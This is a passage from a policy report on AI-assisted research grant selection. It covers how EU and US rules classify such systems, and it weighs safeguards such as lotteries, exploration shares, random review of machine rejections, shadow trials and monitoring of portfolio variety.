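
### Whether grant selection is high-risk under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest ordinary duties on "high-risk" systems. People who use these systems must oversee them properly, and the Act specifically mentions that they should be aware of automation bias. Organisations must keep logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role.

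The EU AI Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, and choosing research grants is not one of them, though some funding might fall under other entries. The list includes systems for recruiting and selecting workers, which might cover a fellowship that pays a scientist's salary, and systems that decide who gets into educational institutions, which could cover some doctoral awards. Another entry covers essential public benefits and services, but a competitive grant for a laboratory is unlikely to count as one.

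Even a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never if it profiles people. The GDPR defines profiling to include automated processing that evaluates a person's performance at work. Rees and Wilsdon's proposal to have AI build profiles of applicants could therefore bring more legal duties than an AI tool that reads an anonymous research plan, at least for fellowships that resemble jobs.

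The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the uses on this list. Until regulators or courts decide a case about funding, funders will have to classify their own systems, and they have an interest in concluding that a grant competition isn't on the list.

### Rules for US agencies

The main US rules are in M-25-21, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office. It calls an AI use "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including a person's or organisation's access to important government resources and programmes. Agencies had a year to meet minimum standards for such uses or stop them. They must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate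 it and give people a way to appeal.

Research grants are not among the uses that the memo presumes to be high-impact, so each agency has to decide whether its own use qualifies. The definition of high-impact could plausibly cover a model that rejects proposals. ARPA-H could argue that its summaries are not a principal basis for any decision, because experts make all the evaluations. That argument would be convincing if the experts also read the full submissions.

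The memo might not cover NIH's text scan, because it applies to AI, and software that only searches for words on a fixed list would probably not count as AI. The EU's AI Act has a similar boundary. An agency that affects many grants with a simple tool can therefore have fewer duties than one that tries an LLM on a handful.

An executive order of August 2025 put the responsibility on named officials. Senior political appointees must review discretionary grants and may not "ministerially ratify or routinely defer to the recommendations of others". The order was mainly meant to reduce peer reviewers' influence, but an appointee who approved an AI-generated list without reading it would also seem to break that instruction. However, the order gives rejected applicants no right to enforce it.

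US courts can also overturn arbitrary agency decisions. The humanities ruling makes it harder for officials to blame a chatbot, but it concerned grants that scholars already held. An applicant whose new proposal fails has a weaker claim, because agencies traditionally have wide discretion over how to divide a budget.

### How much human panels explain

Applicants to ordinary competitions also learn little about why they lost, and at some US agencies they may soon learn less. NSF staff can now write one of the two required reviews of a proposal, according to Briefly's *NSF Lowers Grant Review Requirements, NIH Hunts for Phrases*. *NSF Just Gutted Its Peer Review Process* (Cummings, 2026) reports that review summaries will shrink from a page to between three and five sentences. An AI tool that gave every applicant a detailed and accurate critique could improve on this.

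NIH plans to stop telling grant applicants their peer-review scores. Applicants would still receive the reviewers' critiques and one of three broad ratings, according to SEJ's *NIH Plan To Keep Peer-Review Scores For Grants Secret Draws Concern* (2026), which quotes a report in *Science*. NIH argues that staff would then have to consider the reviewers' comments more closely. NSF and many agencies abroad already use broad ratings. Such ratings may also more accurately represent what reviewers know, since small differences between high scores are poor predictors of later results.

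The plan would make it harder for outsiders to see when staff depart from the reviewers' ranking. Suppose NIH receives 1,000 applications and can fund 150. The top rating would go to 250 of them, so at least 100 applicants with that rating would get nothing. At present, an applicant who is rejected despite one of the ten best scores knows that something other than the score must explain it, and can ask what. Under the plan, that applicant would have the same rating as someone who came 240th. If staff favoured certain topics, or relied on a model that did, outsiders could see this from the ratings only when staff chose an application from a lower group.

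Researchers would also lose a way to check AI tools. Thelwall and colleagues could measure how well LLMs agreed with reviewers because UKRI gave them the individual scores. With only three groups, they could not have tested whether a model can distinguish the best applications from merely good ones, as most funding decisions require. NIH could withhold its scores from programme staff and applicants but release them to researchers in confidence after making the awards.

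## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Notice and a right of appeal help applicants who can tell that something went wrong, but most applicants whom a model wrongly rejects can't. Nobody appeals on behalf of a subject that slowly loses its share of the budget, so funders also need safeguards that don't depend on complaints. They have tested several, but mostly in competitions judged by people rather than models.

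### Lotteries among good proposals

Reviewers cannot reliably rank strong proposals. Partial randomisation addresses this by drawing lots among proposals that are good enough to fund. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, suggested that reviewers pick out the best proposals and leave the final choice to a draw. At least 11 funders have started using or testing some version since 2022, according to *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* ("Why are more and more research funds drawing lots?") (返朴, 2026), a Chinese science outlet's summary of a *Nature* report.

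SNSF draws lots only among proposals that its reviewers can't separate. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, describe a way to identify them. They treat each score as a sum:

score = overall average + quality of the proposal + strictness of the assessor + random error

A statistical model uses all the scores to estimate each proposal's rank and how uncertain that rank is. Suppose the funder can afford ten awards. A proposal that probably ranks between 4th and 7th is funded outright, while one that probably ranks between 8th and 13th enters the lottery. For these ranges, Heyard and colleagues use the interval that has a 50% chance of containing the true rank. They call this a political choice to keep the lottery small, since a 95% interval would bring in many more proposals.

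Research Professional News reported that SNSF tried tie-break lotteries in a fellowship scheme between 2018 and 2020, then extended them to all its schemes. These lotteries sacrifice almost no quality because they choose only among nearly equal proposals. But they do little for unusual research, because a proposal that every reviewer scores low never gets near the funding line. A funder could add an LLM to the calculation as another assessor and correct for its generous scoring. But if all the scores came from similar LLMs, the calculation would count their shared preferences as quality.

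The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, added a lottery to its "Experiment!" programme, which gave up to €120,000 for risky ideas. From 2017, a jury picked its winners and marked which other proposals were good enough to fund. The foundation then drew the same number again at random from all the fundable proposals, including the jury's winners. This produced two groups of grantees from the same applicants, one chosen by the jury and one by lottery.

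The two groups had very similar publications, patents and later careers, according to DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025). The lottery also brought in more women, more early-career researchers and more projects from small subjects. This is the best evidence that a draw can widen the range of people and projects funded without visible harm. However, the programme made only 183 grants, some of them before the lottery began, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference in quality. Staff and jury had also removed most of the roughly 5,000 applications before the draw. The foundation insists on such a quality check in its *8 theses for a lot element in research funding*.

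The largest trial is at the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences. Since 2022 it has awarded its small research grants by lottery among all proposals that pass a quality threshold, about 60% of the total. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%.

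Their share of awards was two percentage points below their share of applications both before and after the change, so the lottery seems to have worked mainly by changing who applied. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) support this in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, where they used two British Academy fellowship schemes as a comparison and estimated that the lottery attracted about 500 extra applicants a year. They suggest that a wider pool of applicants could bring a wider range of ideas, but they measured the applicants' characteristics, not their research topics. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know how the research turned out.

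Holding a lottery among a large share of proposals discards much of the information about merit in their scores. Suppose a funder can support 10% of proposals and the scores follow a bell curve. If it funds the top 10%, the winners' scores average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If it draws lots among the top 60%, they average 0.64. If scores correlate with merit at 0.3, the winners' average merit is a third of a standard deviation lower under the lottery.

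In return, the draw weakens the effect of any preference in the scores. In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations gave one small topic about 40% more grants. With the draw, it would get only about 12% more. The draw would help against a biased AI model as much as against biased people, but it would not help a proposal the model had scored below the threshold.

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out another flaw in such draws. The lottery may fund only the weaker of two proposals that pass the threshold, even if every reviewer prefers the other. SNSF's method mostly avoids this because it would fund a clearly stronger proposal outright. The philosopher Baptiste Bedessem has a broader objection, which 返朴 also reports. A project's value depends on how it fits with existing methods and open questions, and a draw can't take this into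 account as an expert can. That is a good reason to have experts decide what enters the draw, though an expert who scores proposals one at a time may also overlook the rest of the portfolio.

### Drawing lots before anyone reviews

Funders that use AI triage mainly want to reduce the reviewing load, and a lottery can do that too. The German Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education tried one in a programme for university teaching. In 2024, 6,033 applicants each submitted a summary of up to 1,500 characters. The foundation picked 500 of them at random to write full proposals, and reviewers chose 152 of the 461 proposals it received.

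Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that this process cost €4.2 million in working time and that a conventional competition would have cost €13.1 million. Most of the saving came from applicants writing fewer full proposals, each of which took the applicant and any collaborators about 72 hours. AI triage of full proposals saves reviewers' time but not the time spent writing the proposals.

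Women received about 47% of the awards under the lottery and 38% in the first round, when the foundation considered proposals in order of arrival. Because the first round worked this way, the result does not show that a lottery is fairer to women than ordinary peer review. Reviewers found the proposals about as good as they expected. Applicants were almost evenly divided over whether they preferred the lottery, and most thought a conventional competition was fairer.

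A random cut is less accurate than even a weak model, but it treats every topic alike. A model may repeatedly misjudge the same kind of research, so a funder that cares about variety might reasonably choose the random cut.

AI-written proposals complicate this choice. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) explains why lotteries should reduce wasted effort. In an ordinary competition, applicants have to work harder as awards become scarcer. In a lottery, they compete only for a place in the draw, which is worth less when there are fewer awards, so they have less reason to work for it. But if an AI agent can write a passable proposal with almost no effort, applicants gain by entering as many as they can, and a funder would then have to limit entries per person. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027*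 already requires applicants to wait at least one full round before resubmitting an unsuccessful proposal.

### Setting aside an exploration share

An exploration share, which the funder awards without using the model's ranking, is meant to stop a small preference from growing as the model learns from its own past choices. In the earlier feedback model, each round multiplies the log-odds of approach A's share by *g*. If the funder splits a fraction *e* of its awards evenly between A and B:

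A's new share = (1 − *e*) × share the model would give A + *e* ÷ 2

When the shares are nearly equal, the model multiplies any imbalance by *g*, and the exploration share then multiplies it by (1 − *e*). The imbalance shrinks if (1 − *e*) × *g* is less than 1. With *g* = 1.2, it shrinks only if *e* is more than one-sixth, or about 17%.

| Exploration share | A's share at the start | A's share after 10 rounds |
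|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 92% |
| 10% | 60% | 69% |
| 17% | 60% | 59% |
| 30% | 60% | 52% |

An exploration share of 17% is only just enough to restore balance, so the recovery is very slow. At 10%, the imbalance keeps growing until A has about 85% of the awards.

The calculation assumes that A and B have equal merit. If A is really better, an even split wastes some money, though perhaps not much. Suppose projects on A succeed 15% of the time and those on B 10%. If a funder makes 200 awards and sets aside 17% of them for exploration, split evenly, 17 awards go to B. Even if the model would have given every award to A, the funder should expect to lose less than one success out of 30. The funder also keeps learning about B, which it could not do if B received nothing.

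In practice, a funder rarely knows which approach its model will neglect, so it would have to draw lots among all the sound proposals the model did not select. B would then receive half of these awards only if it supplied half of the proposals. People would also have to decide which proposals are sound, because a model deciding this could exclude the same research again.

*Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* cites modelling in which adding a random element works better than relying entirely on experts' judgement of past experience. The closest real example is the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, which, according to Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress*, chooses twelve projects by peer review and then draws twelve more at random from the remaining high-quality applications. The Scientist's *Q&A* reports that the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark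 planned a three-year mix of committee selection and lottery for grants that make up roughly 10% of its research project funding. Both schemes began with human judgement, and no funder appears to have tested setting aside a share of funding for exploration alongside an AI ranking.

### Sending some rejected proposals to full review

With a random bypass, the funder sends a random sample of machine-rejected proposals to full review, to see how many of them the reviewers would have supported. The reviewers must not know which proposals the model rejected, or they may score those proposals lower.

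The sample has to be large enough to find mistakes. Suppose reviewers would have funded 5% of the rejected proposals. The chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one of them is:

1 − 0.95^*n*

If 5% of automated rejections are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong rejection. So if reviewers check 59 rejected proposals and would fund none of them, the funder can be fairly confident that the rate of wrong rejections is below 5%. If the reviewers would fund three of the 59, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Estimating a rate near 5% to within two percentage points would take a sample of about 460.

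The share of saved reviewing that a check uses up depends mainly on the size of the funder. If 5% of machine rejections were mistakes, a funder that rejected 2,000 proposals would have to send 59 of them to full review for a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. That would use 3% of the reviews it had saved. The "la Caixa" Foundation's system rejected only 76 proposals in 2025, so the same error rate would mean about four mistakes. For the same chance of finding one, the foundation would have to send 40 of the 76 to full review, using more than half of the 228 reviews it saved. It could spread the sample over several years, but it plans to retrain its models annually, so the results would describe a mixture of different models.

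A bypass would also improve the training data. The foundation intends to count proposals that the AI stage rejects as examples of low quality, although no expert has scored them, so the model would be trained on its own earlier predictions. If a funder sent one in ten of its rejected proposals to full review, it could train the model on the reviewers' scores instead, counting each one ten times.

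However, a bypass reveals only disagreements between the model and the reviewers. If both undervalue unusual research, the sample will look reassuring, and the funder could discover the mistake only by funding some projects that both had rejected.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of random bypass in AI triage, but the "la Caixa" Foundation uses a similar safeguard for the software that matches proposals to reviewers. *Funder experimentation with AI* (Stafford, 2026) reports that people check 10% of the matches. The foundation also tracks the share of reviewers who say they lack expertise on a proposal, which has stayed at about 20% a year.

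### Running the AI without letting it decide

Shadow trials have the best record of any safeguard in AI selection. The AI runs alongside the normal process, which costs more than the normal process alone, but no applicant loses a grant because of the AI. The 2022 trial at "la Caixa" showed that the system would have removed an applicant who went on to win. In live use, no one could have discovered this error, because the applicant would have been removed before they could win.

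UKRI and the UK Metascience Unit, a government team that studies how research works, plan to compare what an AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made. The overall rate of agreement could easily mislead. If 20% of the applications won funding, a program that rejected everything would agree with 80% of the decisions. UKRI would therefore need to report how many of the funded applications the AI would have chosen, and how many of the rejected ones.

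Even close agreement with past decisions would not show that the AI can identify merit, because those decisions may be wrong. UKRI can find out what became of projects that it funded and the AI would have rejected, but it has no such results for projects that it turned down and the AI would have funded. New reviewers could compare the two groups without knowing which was which, though this would add another opinion rather than evidence of results. If an LLM was trained after the awards, its training data may also include information about the winning projects, which would make it look more accurate than it would be on new proposals.

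The retrospective trial could reveal more about the variety of the AI's choices than about their merit. It will produce two sets of choices from the same applications, so UKRI could compare their topics and see whether the AI would have funded a narrower range. The trial could not show how applicants would have changed their proposals if they had expected an AI to judge them.

RoRI is organising a similar test of people, with UKRI as the leading participant. Stafford reports that the aim is to see whether agency staff can predict which proposals are least likely to succeed, again without affecting decisions. The results could provide a human comparison for AI triage, and a funder might find that its own staff do the job just as well.

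Stanford Impact Labs has gone further than UKRI by testing an AI system in a live funding round. The system researched each proposal, then ranked the proposals by making more than a thousand comparisons between pairs of them. In a test on over 200 applications from four earlier years, the organization found that the AI was as good as its generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals it had eventually funded. The AI cost about $200 per round, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process.

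This comparison put the AI at a disadvantage in one way, because the lab could fund only proposals that its reviewers had shortlisted. Any good proposal that the AI rated highly but the reviewers dropped therefore counted against the AI. But the AI may also have had an unfair advantage, because a system that searches the literature about an old proposal could find publications from the funded project.

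In the 2025–26 round, people assessed the proposals as usual, and the lab showed the AI's reports to the main decision makers only shortly before they settled the shortlist. This order makes it harder for the AI to influence people's first impressions. It also lets a funder measure the AI's effect if the decision makers write down their choices before they see the reports. The lab says the reports contained points that reviewers had missed and informed decisions on borderline proposals. It could have learned more by revealing the reports for a random half of those proposals and comparing the outcomes.

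The lab also found early signs that the AI might affect some fields or methods more than others. It could not tell whether this was bias or better judgement. Letting randomly chosen applications bypass the AI, or adding a second group of reviewers, would help answer this, but the lab receives only about 70 applications a year, too few to study many fields separately.

### Keeping funders' judgements different

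Funders can reduce the risk that they all reject the same good proposal by choosing different models, writing their own criteria or leaving some competitions entirely to people. In the earlier example of five funders that each accept 10% of proposals, a proposal's chance of support was 10% when they all judged identically. If one funder judges independently, the chance rises to 19%. For research that the shared model always rejects, the chance rises from zero to 10%.

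Keeping funders' systems independent costs money, because each funder has to build and test its own. It may also reduce accuracy somewhat, since the most accurate LLMs tend to make the most similar mistakes. The evidence for this safeguard comes from simulations of hiring and from tests of LLMs on exam questions and conference papers. No group of funders has tried it in a grant competition.

Sharing code and models helps small organisations. For a trial of reviewer matching at a 2025 conference, Stafford and a colleague used code that SNSF had published and SPECTER2, a freely available model of scientific texts. They ran everything on local computers after the conference had made its decisions, and the matching scores predicted how suitable reviewers felt they were for the submissions they had read. The test might never have happened if they had needed to build a model first. Sharing is less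 risky for matching than for scoring, provided that people still judge the proposals. However, if every funder adopted the same matching tool, they might all end up with the same reviewers.

### Watching the whole portfolio

A funder can stop funding a subject even if each of its thousands of decisions is defensible. To notice this, it has to track applications, machine rejections and awards by topic, as well as the variety, balance and disparity of the awards as a whole. Ikeda and Thakur propose AI analysis of grant applications, and this could also show which topics a selection tool is removing.

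One round usually has too few proposals to reveal a problem. Suppose a model rejects 20% of all proposals but 26% of the 100 submitted each round on one topic. In one round, that would be about 26 rejections instead of 20, and a difference of that size often arises by chance. Over three rounds, it would be about 78 instead of 60, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. A funder that monitors 30 topics should still expect an occasional false alarm.

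The higher rate could also mean that proposals on the topic are weaker. Monitoring alone can't show which explanation is right, but it can identify a topic to investigate. The funder could then send more of that topic's rejected proposals to full review.

The lottery trials show how easily funders overlook topics. The British Academy published detailed figures on ethnicity and institutions but none on subjects. The Volkswagen Foundation recorded the field each applicant named, which allowed it to find that small fields did better in the draw. But a field is a coarse category, and "neuroscience" could keep the same share of the budget while one explanation of Alzheimer's disease replaced all the others. No funder appears to have reported how an AI tool changed the variety of its awards.

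### Paying for questions that aren't ready

None of these safeguards helps a good question that nobody can yet turn into a competitive proposal. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) give the example of a researcher who wants to know how AI-driven news systems serve speakers of a small language. No dataset exists, and the researcher might spend the first year creating one. A rival who studies an English-language system already has data and early results. A panel could reasonably judge the rival's project more feasible, but if panels always do so, past neglect of the small language will keep it poorly studied.

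Trattner and LaRosa expect AI to make this worse. As polished writing becomes less informative, panels may rely more on preliminary data, existing partnerships and past delivery, all of which depend partly on earlier funding. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon have suggested reserving money for groups that would lose out under a system based on track records. Trattner and LaRosa reply that this leaves open how a researcher would first build a record.

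One proposed safeguard is for funders to offer small preparation grants and judge them by how much uncertainty they resolve. A grant that showed that a dataset could not be built would then count as a success. These grants could also save money. Suppose, as an invented example, that a full project costs £300,000 and only 30% of the ideas in a new area are feasible. Funding every idea in full costs £1 million for each feasible project. If a £30,000 grant for each idea can first establish whether it is feasible, the total falls to £400,000 per feasible project, including the preparation grants for ideas that turn out not to be feasible.

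That saving depends on money being available for the second stage. In *The False Hope of Pilot Grants in a Politicized Era*, Shafer and Aswani (2026), two health policy researchers who have won several pilot grants, say they used the money to hire assistants and build datasets that led to further research. But pilot grants often don't pay the researcher's own salary, and Shafer and Aswani think these grants are now much less likely to lead to a large federal grant, especially on politically sensitive subjects. A preparation grant would also do little good if the next competition used a model that undervalued the topic.

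Trattner and LaRosa want universities to support early ideas as well, and to be accountable for the research this support makes possible. They point to the James Lind Alliance, a British programme in which patients, carers and clinicians jointly choose priorities for health research, as a way to decide which questions matter. Experts still judge the resulting studies. The proposal is reasonable, but it rests on argument and on evidence that early grants lead to later ones. Nobody has tested whether preparation grants of this kind broaden a portfolio, with or without AI selection.

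### What the funders' handbook leaves out

*Funding by Algorithm*, the RoRI handbook, gives the most detailed practical advice for funders. Its ten recommendations are mostly about how to run an AI project well. Newman-Griffis and colleagues advise funders to start from a specific problem, compare several methods, document their systems, keep people involved in decisions and set up a body to oversee all uses of AI. They also recommend in-house expertise, even for tools a funder buys. This is sound advice, and a funder without such expertise would struggle to run a random bypass or a shadow trial.

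The handbook also warns that machine learning may penalise original ideas that differ from past successes. But few of its recommendations address that risk directly:

| Safeguard | Tested with human review | Tested with AI selection | Handbook's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial randomisation | Yes, by several funders | No | Mentions it, but does not recommend it |
| Exploration share | Partly, in Austria | No | None |
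| Random bypass | No | No | None |
| Shadow trial | Under way for staff triage | Yes, by "la Caixa" and Stanford Impact Labs | Test on past applications |
| Different models | No | Only outside grant-making | Adapt tools to each funder |
| Monitoring variety | Partly, in Germany | No | None |
| Preparation grants | No | No | None |

The handbook covers many uses of AI besides selection, and several of the missing safeguards would be useful even if no funder used AI. RoRI works on some of these safeguards outside the handbook, for example by keeping a catalogue of lottery trials. Still, a funder that followed all ten of the handbook's recommendations could narrow its portfolio without noticing.

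The handbook's best idea for closing this gap is a randomised trial. Newman-Griffis and colleagues suggest that a funder randomly assign applications to the usual process or to one in which AI helps to prioritise them, with people overseeing every decision. Unlike a retrospective comparison, this would show what happens when staff act on the AI's output. They propose to judge the trial by the final awards and the time saved. By those measures, the AI process would look like a success if it saved months of work and led to the usual number of awards, even if most of the funded projects were on the same few topics. The funder could also compare how varied the two sets of awards are at little extra cost, because it would already have the text of every proposal.
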